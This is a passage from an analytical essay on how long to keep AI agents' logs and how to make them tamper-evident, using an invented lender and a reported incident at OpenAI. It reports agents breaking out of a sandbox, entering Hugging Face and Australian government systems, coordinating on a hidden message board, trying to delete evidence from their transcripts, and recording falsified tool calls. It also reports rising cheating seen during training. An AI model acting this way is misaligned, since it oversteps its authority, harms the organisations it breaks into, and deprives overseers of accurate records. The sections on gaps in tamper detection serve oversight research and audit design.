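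Neither a longer window nor a tamper-evident log would have corrected these entries. Where an operator keeps the log does matter for another kind of tampering, which is changing the log afterwards. Many of the agents wanted to remove evidence from their transcripts. Some realised that they could edit or delete log files inside their own containers, but correctly concluded that those files were not the copy that mattered. The team found no case of an agent successfully editing its real transcript afterwards, though it can't rule one out. Agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems after 13 July, and the team did not see the transcripts from that period.

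### Records that exist but stay out of reach

OpenAI also defined the investigation's relevant dates as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the team read came from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were outside the agreed scope. The three investigators could ask for more data, and OpenAI gave them more several times, but they could not search its systems themselves.

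The team also could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too. As a result, the team could not re-run any of the model's decisions or test what had caused them, even though the weights still existed. The restriction may well have been a sensible precaution, since the model had just broken into another company.

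OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They also admit considering that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their findings.

Even with access, three investigators could not read a thousand transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they expect other errors remain and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

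A longer window has limited value when capture is poor. For a rough calculation, suppose that a log captures any given action with probability *c*, independently of when someone asks about it. The chance that the action is still on record when someone asks is then *c* × *F*(*W*). With *c* at 90% and the exponential delays from before, a one-year window gives 88.7%. Keeping the log forever would raise this to 90%, while improving capture to 95% with the same one-year window would raise it to 93.6%.

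### How expiry could have made it worse

The investigators arrived on 29 July, when the entries from the main period were 16 to 22 days old. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that the selection was incomplete, and for the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. By then the entries were 33 to 40 days old.

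If OpenAI had deleted such transcripts after 30 days and made no exception for this incident, the first two visits could have gone ahead much as they did, but the larger set would have been gone by the third. The loss would have affected the findings. For example, the team at first took "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. It learned only on the third visit that the term was part of the name of an agent that had been one of the main organisers.

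A retention window therefore has to cover both the delay before an investigation starts and the investigation itself, unless the operator suspends deletion. Investigators rarely know at the start which records they will need. Copying the entries that look relevant on the first day costs less than suspending all deletion, but it would have preserved roughly the selection that Wijk and colleagues found inadequate.

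### OpenAI's search through 50 petabytes

After the attack, OpenAI began to search its older records for other incidents. CNA reported on 1 October 2026 that the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents and was going through roughly 50 petabytes of data. At 730 GB a year, the invented lender would take about 68,000 years to accumulate that much data. According to Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, OpenAI had notified 100 organisations by 26 September.

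TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* reports that OpenAI alerts an organisation whenever it finds a potential problem, before anyone has confirmed that a system was compromised. A notice therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent broke in. The company uses AI to scan for cases where its models changed websites or obtained login credentials, and it is working through the data month by month.

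The most prominent case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine, as part of an internal test of its capabilities. When the agent was refused some of the information, it got round the restrictions and on 18 June entered the systems behind the Medicare statistics portal, where it opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The Australian government says the agent did not reach individual medical data.

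OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later. It told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. Services Australia informed the country's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, on 15 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it should have notified the government sooner.

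The dates allow a test of different windows. Suppose that OpenAI deleted such records on a fixed schedule with no exceptions:

- With a 30-day window, the record would have expired on 18 July, and OpenAI would have had nothing left to find in August.
- With a 60-day window, OpenAI would have found the record six days before it expired. It would have been gone for 24 days when Services Australia heard about the matter.
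- With a 90-day window, the record would have lasted until 16 September, one day after the Signals Directorate learned of the breach.

In each case the Australian authorities would have had to rely on whatever OpenAI chose to copy and on the portal's own logs, which also have a retention window. A web server using the weekly schedule in logrotate's sample configuration would have deleted its entries for 18 June by the end of July, before OpenAI had noticed anything. An organisation that depends on someone else to tell it about a breach needs a window that also covers that party's delay.

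### Measured delays

Other incidents give a few more delays to compare with the assumed median of 60 days. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives dates for two of them. The longest delay comes from *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that relays reporting by the *Guardian*. OpenAI's agents entered a New South Wales government website sometime in June and opened non-public historical bushfire data, and OpenAI found out on 29 September.

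| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took over the Artifactory server as administrators | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| First ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Entered the Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Entered a New South Wales government website | June | 29 September | 91 to 120 days |

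Four cases at one company are too few to estimate *F*. The sample also leaves out the longest delays, because the review is unfinished and any incident that OpenAI has yet to find is still getting older. The two longest delays in the table depend partly on the order in which OpenAI reads its records. The *Guardian* attributed the gap between the two Australian disclosures to the volume of data. Still, the table shows that a company with a large security team and a strong reason to look can take three months or more to notice what its own agents did, which makes a 30-day window hard to defend for agents with internet access.

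The day of discovery is also less clear than a table suggests. The message board began on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using the board in late May. An alert led security staff to the board again on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. Yet the people leading the response to the takeover in July did not realise that the board existed or what it meant. For retention, the delay has to be counted until someone with the power to stop deletion understands that the records matter. That took 69 days, from the first note to 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

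### Stopping deletion at the first alarm

A hold on deletion can shorten the retention window an operator needs. If OpenAI had routinely deleted records after 60 days but suspended all deletion on 20 July, it would have kept everything from about 21 May onwards and could have found the Medicare and New South Wales incidents however late it read about them. The window then only has to cover the time from an act to the first alarm about anything, which is often much shorter than the time until someone discovers that particular act.

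With a 30-day window, the same hold would have come two days too late to save the Medicare record, and all the records from May would also have been gone. OpenAI traces the agents' conduct back to 8 May, when one of them tried to reach the internet through Artifactory because its task depended on files it could not open. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the server. These early episodes, which were up to 73 days old by 20 July, explain how the agents came to use the server for messages.

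The hold also has to be broad. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching health spending, so a hold on cybersecurity test records would not have covered its records. At the time, nobody at OpenAI had a reason to connect the two. But at a company of this size, a broad hold means keeping a huge amount of data about everything else its agents did until the review ends.

Repairs can delete records as well. When OpenAI's security staff discovered the takeover of Artifactory on 5 July, they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They later rebuilt the server, which cleared the message board as a side effect. It was fortunate that they preserved the storage first, because they didn't yet understand what was on the board. If they had rebuilt the server first, as an engineer in a hurry to restore a service might, the server's own copy of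 the agents' early messages would have been lost, regardless of the retention policy.

### Searching late or detecting early

OpenAI could search for these incidents because it had kept the records, but finding them has been slow and expensive. TechCentral.ie reports that the review costs more than $500,000 a day. At $500,000 a day, 90 days would cost $45 million, or about 90 cents per gigabyte if the review covered all 50 petabytes in that time. The figures warrant some caution because they come from OpenAI, which had to explain why it had taken so long to notify people. CNA reports only that the company expects the work to take months.

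Earlier detection would reduce both the cost and the length of the retention window required. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system in which AI reviewers examine an agent's reasoning and tool use while it works. In September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. With a delay that short, even basic log rotation would preserve the evidence.

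That one success is a poor basis for choosing a window. Monitors find the kinds of conduct that their developers thought to look for, and anything they miss comes to light only through a complaint or a search. A faster monitor may therefore shorten the typical delay without shortening the longest ones. In the model at the start, this would lower the median and fatten the tail relative to it, so a window based on the median would look ample, but the logs would be deleted before the slowest cases surfaced.

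Old records also help to improve the monitors. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its new safeguards and found that they would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result probably overstates the monitor's performance, because OpenAI was testing its own system on an incident it had already studied closely. OpenAI says it had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour. It then ran them over transcripts from a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the attack, and found that both complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as training went on. Nobody had measured this at the time, but OpenAI could do so months later because it still had the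 transcripts.

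## What does it cost to keep, search and protect the full record?

If storage were the only cost, the invented lender would have little reason to delete anything. Its log grows by 2 GB a day, or 730 GB a year and 7.3 TB over ten years. Toor, who works for the storage vendor Cloudian, lists the price of ordinary storage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the eastern US as $0.023 per GB per month for the first 50 TB, falling to $0.021 above 500 TB. AWS also sells an archival class called Deep Archive, where customers have to request their data and wait for it. Kanani (2026), in *AWS S3 Glacier Pricing in 2026*, gives its price as $0.00099 per GB per month.

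| What the operator stores | Ordinary storage, per month | Deep Archive, per month |
|---|---|---|
| One year of hashes alone (117 MB) | under 1 cent | under 1 cent |
| The lender's log for 180 days (360 GB) | $8 | $0.36 |
| The lender's log for ten years (7.3 TB) | $168 | $7 |
| 50 petabytes, as in OpenAI's review | $1.05 million | $49,500 |

Google's prices are similar. At the rates in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, the ten-year log would cost $146 a month at $0.020 per GB, or about $9 a month at $0.0012. At AWS's ordinary rate, the lender would pay roughly $10,000 in total over the ten years the log takes to fill up.

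The first row assumes a 32-byte hash for each of the lender's 3.65 million decisions a year. A decision's payload is 6,250 times larger than its hash. Even 50 petabytes (50 million GB) of entries averaging 200 KB would need only about 8 TB of hashes, which would cost $184 a month to store. Storing the hashes needed for proof is therefore cheap at any scale, and payloads account for nearly all of the storage cost.

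### How a log reaches 50 petabytes

Several things can make agents' logs grow that large, though it isn't clear how much each contributed at OpenAI.

One possible explanation is the number and length of the runs. A transcript of five million tokens, a plausible length for those that Wijk and colleagues read, takes up 20 MB at about four bytes per token, the same as 100 loan decisions. But 50 petabytes would hold 2.5 billion such transcripts, so long runs may not be the whole explanation.

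Storing the same text repeatedly can add far more. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, each of which adds 4 KB of text to its context. The run produces 4 MB of new text. But if the log stores the complete context before every step, it stores the first 4 KB a thousand times, the next 4 KB 999 times, and so on, for a total of about 2 GB. That is as much space as the lender's 10,000 daily decisions take up. When a log stores the full context each time, its size grows with the square of the number of steps.

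Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen also produce screenshots. If each screenshot takes 500 KB, a run of 100 steps adds 50 MB. Tool results can be even larger when an agent downloads a dataset or a software package, and every backup multiplies the total. Antipov (2026), in *50 петабайт улик*, relays OpenAI's estimate that one person would need about 66 million years to read the whole archive at 240 words a minute. The estimate treats every byte as plain English text, at about six bytes a word, so it is best taken as an illustration of size.

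### Indexing and retrieval

An operator also needs to search the log. A search tool reads each entry as it arrives, splits it into fields and builds an index of where each value occurs. The lender can find one applicant with a small index, perhaps 100 bytes per decision, that maps application numbers to positions in the log. To find every decision in which the agent mentioned overtime pay, it needs an index of all the text. That index can be a large fraction of the text's size and has to sit on fast disks. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* advises operators to give every entry the same named fields, such as time, session, type of operation and outcome, because free text is hard to query at scale.

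Archiving logs saves money on storage, but reading them back takes time and costs extra. Kanani puts the cost of restoring 10 TB from Deep Archive at $200 and the wait at 12 hours. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, a customer pays the ordinary rate for the restored copy as well as the archive rate for the original. At these prices, restoring all 50 petabytes would cost $1 million, and keeping the copy for a month would cost another $1.05 million. One full reading would therefore cost about as much as the operator saves in two months of archiving.

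The GDELT Project's *GCP Tips & Tricks* reports a similar result for a 3-petabyte archive on Google's cloud. The Coldline storage class was up to four times cheaper than ordinary storage when only a few files were read each month, but it cost almost the same when the whole archive was read each month.

For each file in Deep Archive, AWS bills 40 KB of extra metadata, 8 KB of it at the ordinary rate, so archiving each 200 KB decision separately would roughly double the lender's storage bill. The lender would do better to archive each day as one 2 GB file, but it would then have to restore the whole day to read one applicant's record. Restoring the file costs only about 4 cents but exposes everyone else's record from that day as well.

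### Who reads it, and how closely

Reading the record costs far more than storing it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used roughly $400,000 in API credits for model calls over their six days at OpenAI, which gave them the credits free. That is about $300 for each of roughly 1,300 transcripts, although some of the credits went on analysing the message board.

If those transcripts averaged five million tokens, the team spent about $15,000 per gigabyte. OpenAI's review comes to about 90 cents per gigabyte if it lasts 90 days. Some of the gap comes from accounting, because credits are priced for customers and OpenAI is using its own hardware. Most of it probably comes from how closely the two groups read the records. OpenAI's system runs a series of AI checks to narrow down the records, and people look only at what remains. Wijk and colleagues used large trees of agents to answer seven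 detailed questions about the same events.

The lender would pay about $660 to skim a year of its log at OpenAI's rate, and about $11 million to read it as closely as Wijk and colleagues did. Reading only the refused applicant's record that closely would cost about $3. A good index therefore saves much more than cheap storage does, as long as somebody knows which record to look for.

People then have to check what the models find. Antipov reports that OpenAI's staff need between 45 minutes and several days for each flagged case. If a search of the lender's records for the year flagged one decision in a thousand, staff would have 3,650 cases to check, which would take about 2,700 hours at 45 minutes each. Models also write analysis that people have to read. The agents used by Wijk and colleagues wrote well over a thousand pages, much of which was hard to understand and obscured the most important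 findings.

Operators can instead have a model read each record as the agent produces it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. If the lender paid 10 cents for the model calls behind each decision, monitoring at that rate would cost $73,000 a year. The lender would pay this even in years when nothing went wrong, but it would learn of some faults before anyone complained.

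### The cost of a theft or a subpoena

Keeping a record can also harm the people in it and the company that holds it. With a 180-day window, the lender holds 1.8 million applications at any time. With a ten-year window, it would eventually hold 36.5 million. Suppose a theft of the log would cost the lender $10 per application in notices, claims and lost business, and the chance of a theft is 1% a year. The expected loss would be $180,000 a year with the short window and $3.65 million with the long one.

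Both assumptions are invented, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. Storing one decision for a year costs about 0.006 cents. If a theft costs $10 per application, the expected cost of theft is higher than the cost of storage unless the chance of theft is below about 1 in 180,000 a year, and few companies could claim that. Encryption and strict access rules lower the risk, but they take staff time and slow legitimate searches.

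A court can also order the lender to hand over its records, and lawyers will usually want to review them first. The more records the lender has kept, the more the lawyers have to review, and the more likely they are to find something that helps the other side. Such evidence hurts the lender, but that harm shouldn't count as a loss to society if the log shows that the lender treated people unlawfully. An operator that considers only its own costs when deciding how long to keep logs will delete them too early.

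To reduce exposure, AWS recommends removing personal data before a log entry reaches storage, which it calls the only reliable place to do so. In a log of loan decisions, that could remove the income figure an applicant is disputing.

### What companies discard

Many companies already keep only a small share of their log data. Dynatrace's *The State of Log Management 2026* (2026) presents a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes of 450 senior leaders responsible for log management at companies with annual revenues of at least $750 million. About half said that their organisation discards logs or never collects them, and these organisations exclude 86% of their log data on average. One line in Dynatrace's announcement applies the 86% to every organisation, but the overall average would be about 43% if the other half excluded nothing and all had logs of the same size.

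Dynatrace sells log management and analysis software, so it benefits if executives worry about the logs they are losing and about their current tools. The survey also covers logs of every kind, most of which are much less important than a record of an AI agent's decisions. The survey is reasonable evidence that large companies often discard logs to save money, but its exact percentages are less reliable.

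Respondents put their spending on logging at nearly $2.5 million a year. At AWS's ordinary rate, that would pay for about 10 petabytes of storage, which suggests that much of the money is spent on ingestion, indexing and queries. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* points out that the teams who decide what to drop are usually responsible for budgets, while a separate security team needs the logs after a breach. The security team therefore has to explain the missing evidence, even though another team dropped the logs and got the credit for the saving.

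The survey also found that AI workloads had increased log volume by 93% in a year. If logs kept growing at that rate, the latest year would always make up almost half of a company's full log, and deleting all entries more than three years old would save only 14% of the space. The company would save more by changing what it logs now than by deleting old entries.

### Ways to keep less

Removing repetition is the best place to start because it can shrink the log without losing information. In the 1,000-step run above, the log can store each step's new text once, with a pointer to the step before, which reduces 2 GB to a little over 4 MB. The lender could also store its lending rules and tool descriptions once instead of in every decision record. If they take up 50 KB of each 200 KB record, this would shrink the log by a quarter. But many records would then depend on one copy, so deleting or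 damaging an old version of the rules would leave the record of every decision that used it incomplete.

Storage tiers also keep the full content, but access is slower. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. However, someone has to sort the entries in advance, and may assign a short period to something that matters later, such as OpenClaw's runtime logs.

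Sampling keeps a random share of the runs. If the lender kept one decision in ten, it could still estimate how often the agent refuses people, and it would have an 88% chance of keeping at least one example of a fault that affected 20 applicants. But it would have only a 10% chance of keeping the record of any particular applicant who complained. The lender also has to sample whole runs, because if it kept each entry with a probability of one in ten, it would almost never have every step of a decision.

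A summary keeps some information about every run, but its author decides what matters. A summary written by a model may also be biased. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worried that its summaries made deceptive behaviour look better than it was. They could check the summaries against the transcripts, but an operator that keeps only the summaries has no way to do this.

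Keeping only flagged runs saves the most space and is the riskiest of these methods. If a monitor flags 1% of runs and catches 80% of misconduct, the log shrinks by 99%, but the operator loses the records of the other 20% of misconduct, which nobody knows about yet. The operator also loses the ordinary runs that an investigator would need for comparison. In the loan case, a refusal caused by a misread income looks like any other refusal, so a monitor would probably not have flagged it.

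These methods work better together. The lender could keep the full records of all flagged decisions and a random 5% of the others, plus a 2 KB extract of every decision, which would take about 50 GB a year instead of 730 GB. This would save about $16 a month in storage for each year of logs, so the only good reason to do it would be to hold fewer people's financial details. The refused applicant's full record would have had about a 6% chance of being kept.

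## How does a log prove that nothing in it was changed or removed?

Suppose the lender did keep the refused applicant's record, and it shows that the agent read her income correctly. She has little reason to believe the record, because the lender's own staff run the machine that stores the log and had 200 days to change an embarrassing figure. To convince her, the lender needs evidence that it could not have produced after the event.

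Hashes can provide this evidence, because changing one digit of an income figure completely changes the record's 32-byte hash. The lender could hash every entry and send the hashes to someone outside the company, but that person would have to store 10,000 new hashes a day. A more convenient method is to combine the hashes into a single one that depends on every entry in the log.

### Chaining each entry to the one before

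The simplest way to do this is a hash chain, in which each link covers a new entry and the previous link. Crosby and Wallach write it as

*C*ᵢ = H(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is the new entry, *C*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous link, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The newest link therefore depends on every entry since the log began.

If the lender changes entry 3 in a log of eight, the entry no longer matches *C*₃. The lender can compute a new *C*₃, but then *C*₄ is wrong, and so on up to *C*₈. Anyone who wrote down the old *C*₈ will notice the difference. The same happens if the lender deletes an entry or swaps two of them.

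To check a single entry, an auditor has to recompute every link after it. Suppose she holds *C*₈ and wants to know whether a record was entry 3. If the lender gives her *C*₂, she can compute *C*₃, but she needs all of entries 4 to 8 to get from there to *C*₈. The lender could chain hashes of the records instead, which would keep other people's finances out of the proof. But to check the first decision of a year against the last link, the auditor would still need about 3.65 million hashes, or 117 MB. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the average at 40 million hashes, which comes to 800 MB at 20 bytes each.

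An ordinary laptop can process 117 MB in about a second, so a chain is good enough for a lender whose auditor visits once a year. It works badly if thousands of applicants each want to check one record.

### A Merkle tree over eight entries

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that someone checking one entry can skip nearly all the others. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives exact rules for building one. It specifies version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Website owners can search these logs for certificates that an authority has wrongly issued in their name. The same tree structure works for any kind of data.

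In the tree below, the numbers are entries and the letters are hashes.

```
                   root
               /          \
          ABCD              EFGH
         /    \            /    \
       AB      CD        EF      GH
      /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
     |    |  |    |    |    |  |    |
     1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

The lender computes it from the bottom up:

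- A = H(0 ‖ entry 1), and likewise for B to H
- AB = H(1 ‖ A ‖ B), and likewise for CD, EF and GH
- ABCD = H(1 ‖ AB ‖ CD), and likewise for EFGH
- root = H(1 ‖ ABCD ‖ EFGH)

The leading byte, 0 or 1, distinguishes entries from pairs of hashes. Without it, somebody could join the hashes A and B, present the result as a log entry, and show that its hash, AB, is in the tree.

An inclusion proof for entry 6 consists of the three hashes E, GH and ABCD. The auditor hashes entry 6 herself to get F. She combines E with F to get EF, EF with GH to get EFGH, and then ABCD with EFGH to get the root. If this matches the root she already holds, she has confirmed that entry 6 is in the log at that position without seeing the other seven entries. To deceive her, the lender would have to find different data with the same hash, which is infeasible.

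Now suppose the auditor last visited when the log had four entries and wrote down its root, ABCD. A consistency proof from four entries to eight is a single hash, EFGH. She computes H(1 ‖ ABCD ‖ EFGH) and compares the result with the new root. If the lender had changed entry 2 since her visit, the hash of the left half of the new tree would no longer be ABCD, and no value the lender gave her for EFGH would make the result match.

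The proof is longer if the old log ends partway through a branch. With three entries, the root was the hash of AB and C. The proof from three entries to eight contains C, D, AB and EFGH. The auditor recomputes the old root from AB and C, then computes the new root from all four hashes. Because both calculations use the same AB and C, the first three entries must be the same in both logs.

### How long the proofs get

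An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, which is at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, for a log of *n* entries. Laurie and colleagues give an upper bound for consistency proofs that is one hash higher. Doubling the log adds only one hash to either limit. An inclusion proof takes at most 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, for a year of the lender's decisions, and at most 26 hashes for ten years.

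Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on a log of 80 million events, made by replaying four million events from their department's servers 20 times. The proof for a randomly chosen event averaged 3,100 bytes, compared with the chain's 800 MB. Consistency proofs grew from 1,200 to 2,500 bytes as the distance between the two versions increased from about two events to two million. These proofs are longer than the minimum, partly because the prototype attaches 20 bytes of searchable attributes to every hash.

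The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events, which were in memory, but only 32 a second for events scattered across the whole log, because it had to read those from disk. Hardware has improved a lot since 2009, but old entries are still likely to be on slower storage than new ones.

The tree took up 13.6 GB, almost as much as the 14.0 GB log, because server events are short. It added about 170 bytes per event, which would increase the size of the lender's 200 KB records by less than 0.1%.

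### Rewriting the whole log

These proofs all end in a comparison with a root that the lender computes. If nobody outside the lender has a copy of the root, the lender can change entry 2, rebuild the tree and hand out valid proofs for the altered log. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) acknowledges this limit in a system that checks agents' tool calls on a separate machine and records each verdict in a hash chain. If a privileged user rewrites the entire database, the change is detectable only if someone outside holds the chain's latest link.

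The usual remedy is a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's size and root hash that the lender sends to somebody it doesn't control. From then on, the lender has to produce a log consistent with that statement. The signature prevents it from claiming later that the recipient made the checkpoint up. A checkpoint also helps with dates, because the lender can't have invented an entry on day 200 if a checkpoint from day 0 covers it.

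The recipient needs to store very little. Crosby and Wallach point out that an auditor can safely discard an old checkpoint once a consistency proof has linked it to a new one.

### Cutting off the newest entries

A log that has lost its last hundred entries looks just like a log that never had them. A checkpoint reveals the loss of any entry it covers, but entries added after it can be removed undetected until the next one. If the lender issues checkpoints once a day, it could drop up to 10,000 decisions this way. With hourly checkpoints, it could drop about 400. It could also delay a checkpoint to give itself more time to remove entries, so the recipients should expect checkpoints at fixed times and ask about any that are late.

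A Certificate Transparency log also returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't provide one, the timestamp is evidence that the log has misbehaved.

The lender could similarly print a signed receipt, with the hash of the decision record, on every refusal letter. The applicant could keep the letter and not check the log until day 200. If her entry had disappeared or changed by then, she could prove it with the lender's signature.

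### Showing different logs to different people

The lender could also keep two logs, one for the regulator and one for the applicant's lawyer, each with its own checkpoints. Both would pass every check described so far. This is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving log can defeat their auditing this way, and they leave the remedy outside their specification.

Comparing the two versions exposes a split view. Crosby and Wallach suggest that everyone who receives a checkpoint should pass it on to auditors, or that the operator should publish its checkpoints somewhere everyone sees the same copy, such as a newspaper. A single honest auditor who receives checkpoints from both versions can detect the split, because the operator can't produce a consistency proof between them.

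Independent parties called witnesses make this comparison before anyone relies on a checkpoint. Each witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed. When the lender sends a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof is valid. The regulator and the lawyer accept only checkpoints with enough countersignatures.

The number of signatures a checkpoint should need depends on how far people trust the witnesses. If there are *n* witnesses and a checkpoint needs *k* signatures, two conflicting checkpoints need *k* signatures each, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. If two of three witnesses must sign, one dishonest witness can make a split view possible. If four of five must sign, a split view takes three dishonest witnesses, but the lender can't get a valid checkpoint when two witnesses are offline.

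Witnesses see only sizes, hashes and signatures, so the lender can use them without revealing anyone's finances to them. They can confirm that old entries haven't changed, but because they can't read the entries, they can't tell whether they are true. People who watch a public log can also check its contents. For example, the owner of a website can read Certificate Transparency logs and recognise a certificate it never asked for.

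All of this depends on someone checking. Suppose the lender issues a checkpoint with every decision and auditors follow up a random one in twenty. If the lender replaces a decision right after issuing its checkpoint, the change has a 95% chance of going undetected. If it does this 100 times, the chance that every change goes undetected falls to 0.6%. Random audits are therefore likely to catch repeated tampering but may well miss a single altered refusal, which is why a receipt held by the applicant is so useful.

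### Keys that the machine erases

An intruder who takes over the logging machine also gets its signing key, and could use it to sign a false history. Work by Schneier and Kelsey and by Bellare and Yee, dating from the 1990s, deals with this by changing the key continually:

key *i* + 1 = H(key *i*)

The machine starts with a secret key, and a trusted party elsewhere keeps a copy. The machine uses the key to compute a tag for the first entry that nobody without the key could produce. It then hashes the key to get a new one for the next entry and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in on day 50 finds only the current key. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, the intruder can't recover the earlier keys or produce valid tags for altered entries from days 0 to 49. The trusted party can compute every key from the first one and check all the tags.

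The intruder can still delete the last 20 entries written before the break-in. If the machine then goes on logging, the next tag uses a key 20 steps too far along, and the trusted party will notice. If the log stops there, the trusted party can't tell it from a complete but shorter log unless it knows how many entries to expect. An operator can reduce this risk by having the machine write an entry at regular intervals even when nothing happens.

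This property, known as forward integrity, covers only entries written before the break-in. It also protects the lender from intruders much better than it protects applicants from the lender, because the lender could have kept its own copy of the first key. Crosby and Wallach don't trust the machine at any point. Their design doesn't need the erased keys because the clients that submit events immediately pass each signed commitment to an auditor, but at least one auditor has to be honest.

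### Write-once storage

Hashes can reveal that an entry is missing but can't restore it. Write-once storage blocks overwriting and deletion, in many products until a date set in advance, so a careless administrator or an intruder with an ordinary password can't remove the record.

But an outsider has to take much of this on trust. The applicant must believe that the lender switched the protection on before the disputed decision, that nobody changed the clock or swapped the disks, and that the copy she receives is the one in storage. Crosby and Wallach raise a similar objection to logs that rely on tamper-resistant hardware, since the hardware has to withstand an attacker with complete physical access to it. An outside storage company would be more credible than the lender, but the applicant would then have to trust that company.

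Operators can combine the two methods, using write-once storage to preserve the entries and checkpoints to let outsiders verify them. A Merkle tree suits such storage well because its finished parts never change. In the eight-entry example, ABCD is final as soon as entry 4 arrives, so the machine only has to write it once.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combine most of these methods in a recorder for AI agents and test what each one adds. For every action, the recorder stores the tool call the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what actually ran and what changed as a result. It also stores where the agent's information, code and delegated authority came from. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

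The recorder chains the entries and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100. It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's hash and posts the result as a checkpoint on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. To test the design, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. The table shows how often they detected each kind of tampering.

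| What the attacker did | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Created a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry, one position in ten, because no later link breaks when that entry changes. The Merkle batches caught these changes because the verifier could compare the entry with the hash recorded when the batch closed. An attacker who could also replace that hash would avoid detection until the root had been sent off the machine. The result in the bottom row is true almost by definition, since two different versions have different roots and only one can match the public record. The test is more useful as a check that the software works than as an estimate of how often it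 would catch a real attacker.

The full system adds little overhead. It took about 48 microseconds to record a typical event and used 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Most of the test workloads were synthetic, but they also included replays of five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in total.

Posting the hashes for 100,000 events cost an estimated $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. At those rates, if each decision counts as one event, the lender would pay about $84 a year on the secondary network or $251,000 on the main blockchain to post a checkpoint roughly every 14 minutes. Posting one checkpoint a day on the main blockchain would cost about $2,500 a year.

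Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on anyone to trust. Even then, the operator has to tell a reader which blockchain address belongs to its recorder. They also accept that an ordinary transparency log or timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper if the parties already have an agreed auditor, and they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for purely internal audits. The lender already has a regulator that could receive its checkpoints, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain.

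### Events that never reached the log

None of these methods can show that a log is complete or that its entries are true. A Merkle tree over the records of the Hugging Face attack would have passed every check, even though the records left out actions and included falsified tool calls. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

Sequence numbers help reveal missing entries if something other than the log assigns them. Suppose the lender's application system numbers every application before the agent sees it. If the log contains decisions for applications 41,307 and 41,309 but none for 41,308, the gap needs an explanation. Numbers that the log assigns to its own entries are less useful, because an event that never reached the log leaves no gap.

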